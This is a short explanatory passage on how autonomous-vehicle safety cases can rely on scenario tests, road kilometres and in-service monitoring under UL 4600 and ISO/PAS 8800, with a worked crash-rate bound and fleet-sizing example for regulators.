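A manufacturer can include scenario tests in its safety case without claiming that they cover everything. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, allows this. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as non-prescriptive and based on arguments supported by evidence. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires developers to generate synthetic edge cases to find gaps in the data and the model and to test how far the model generalises, but doesn't prescribe how. So neither UL 4600 nor ISO/PAS 8800 specifies which coverage measure an end-to-end developer should use.

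The weaker argument divides the risk between different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| This version rarely fails in the listed scenario types | Randomly drawn simulations, with some repeated on a track | Unlisted types, and effects that the simulator doesn't reproduce |
| Serious crashes of all kinds stay below a stated rate | Kilometres driven on the road | How far kilometres driven by earlier versions still count |
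| The company will notice new kinds of failure and respond | Monitoring in service, which Regulation 185 requires anyway | Harm that occurs before the response |

Suppose the target is one serious crash per 100 million kilometres. Simulations estimate that the listed scenario types account for at most a fifth of that rate, and the fleet has driven 50 million kilometres without a serious crash. By the rule of three, the road data only show that the total rate is below 6 per 100 million kilometres. A manufacturer using the coverage argument would report that it had met the target, while one using the weaker argument would report the upper limit of 6 and explain why it expects the true rate to be lower.

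A regulator can then use that number to help decide how many cars to allow. At the limit, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving 73 million kilometres a year would have about four serious crashes in its first year, while 100 cars would have a 36% chance of having at least one. The regulator could approve the smaller fleet first and let it grow as crash-free kilometres accumulate. After each major retraining, the regulator would have to decide how many of those kilometres still count as evidence.
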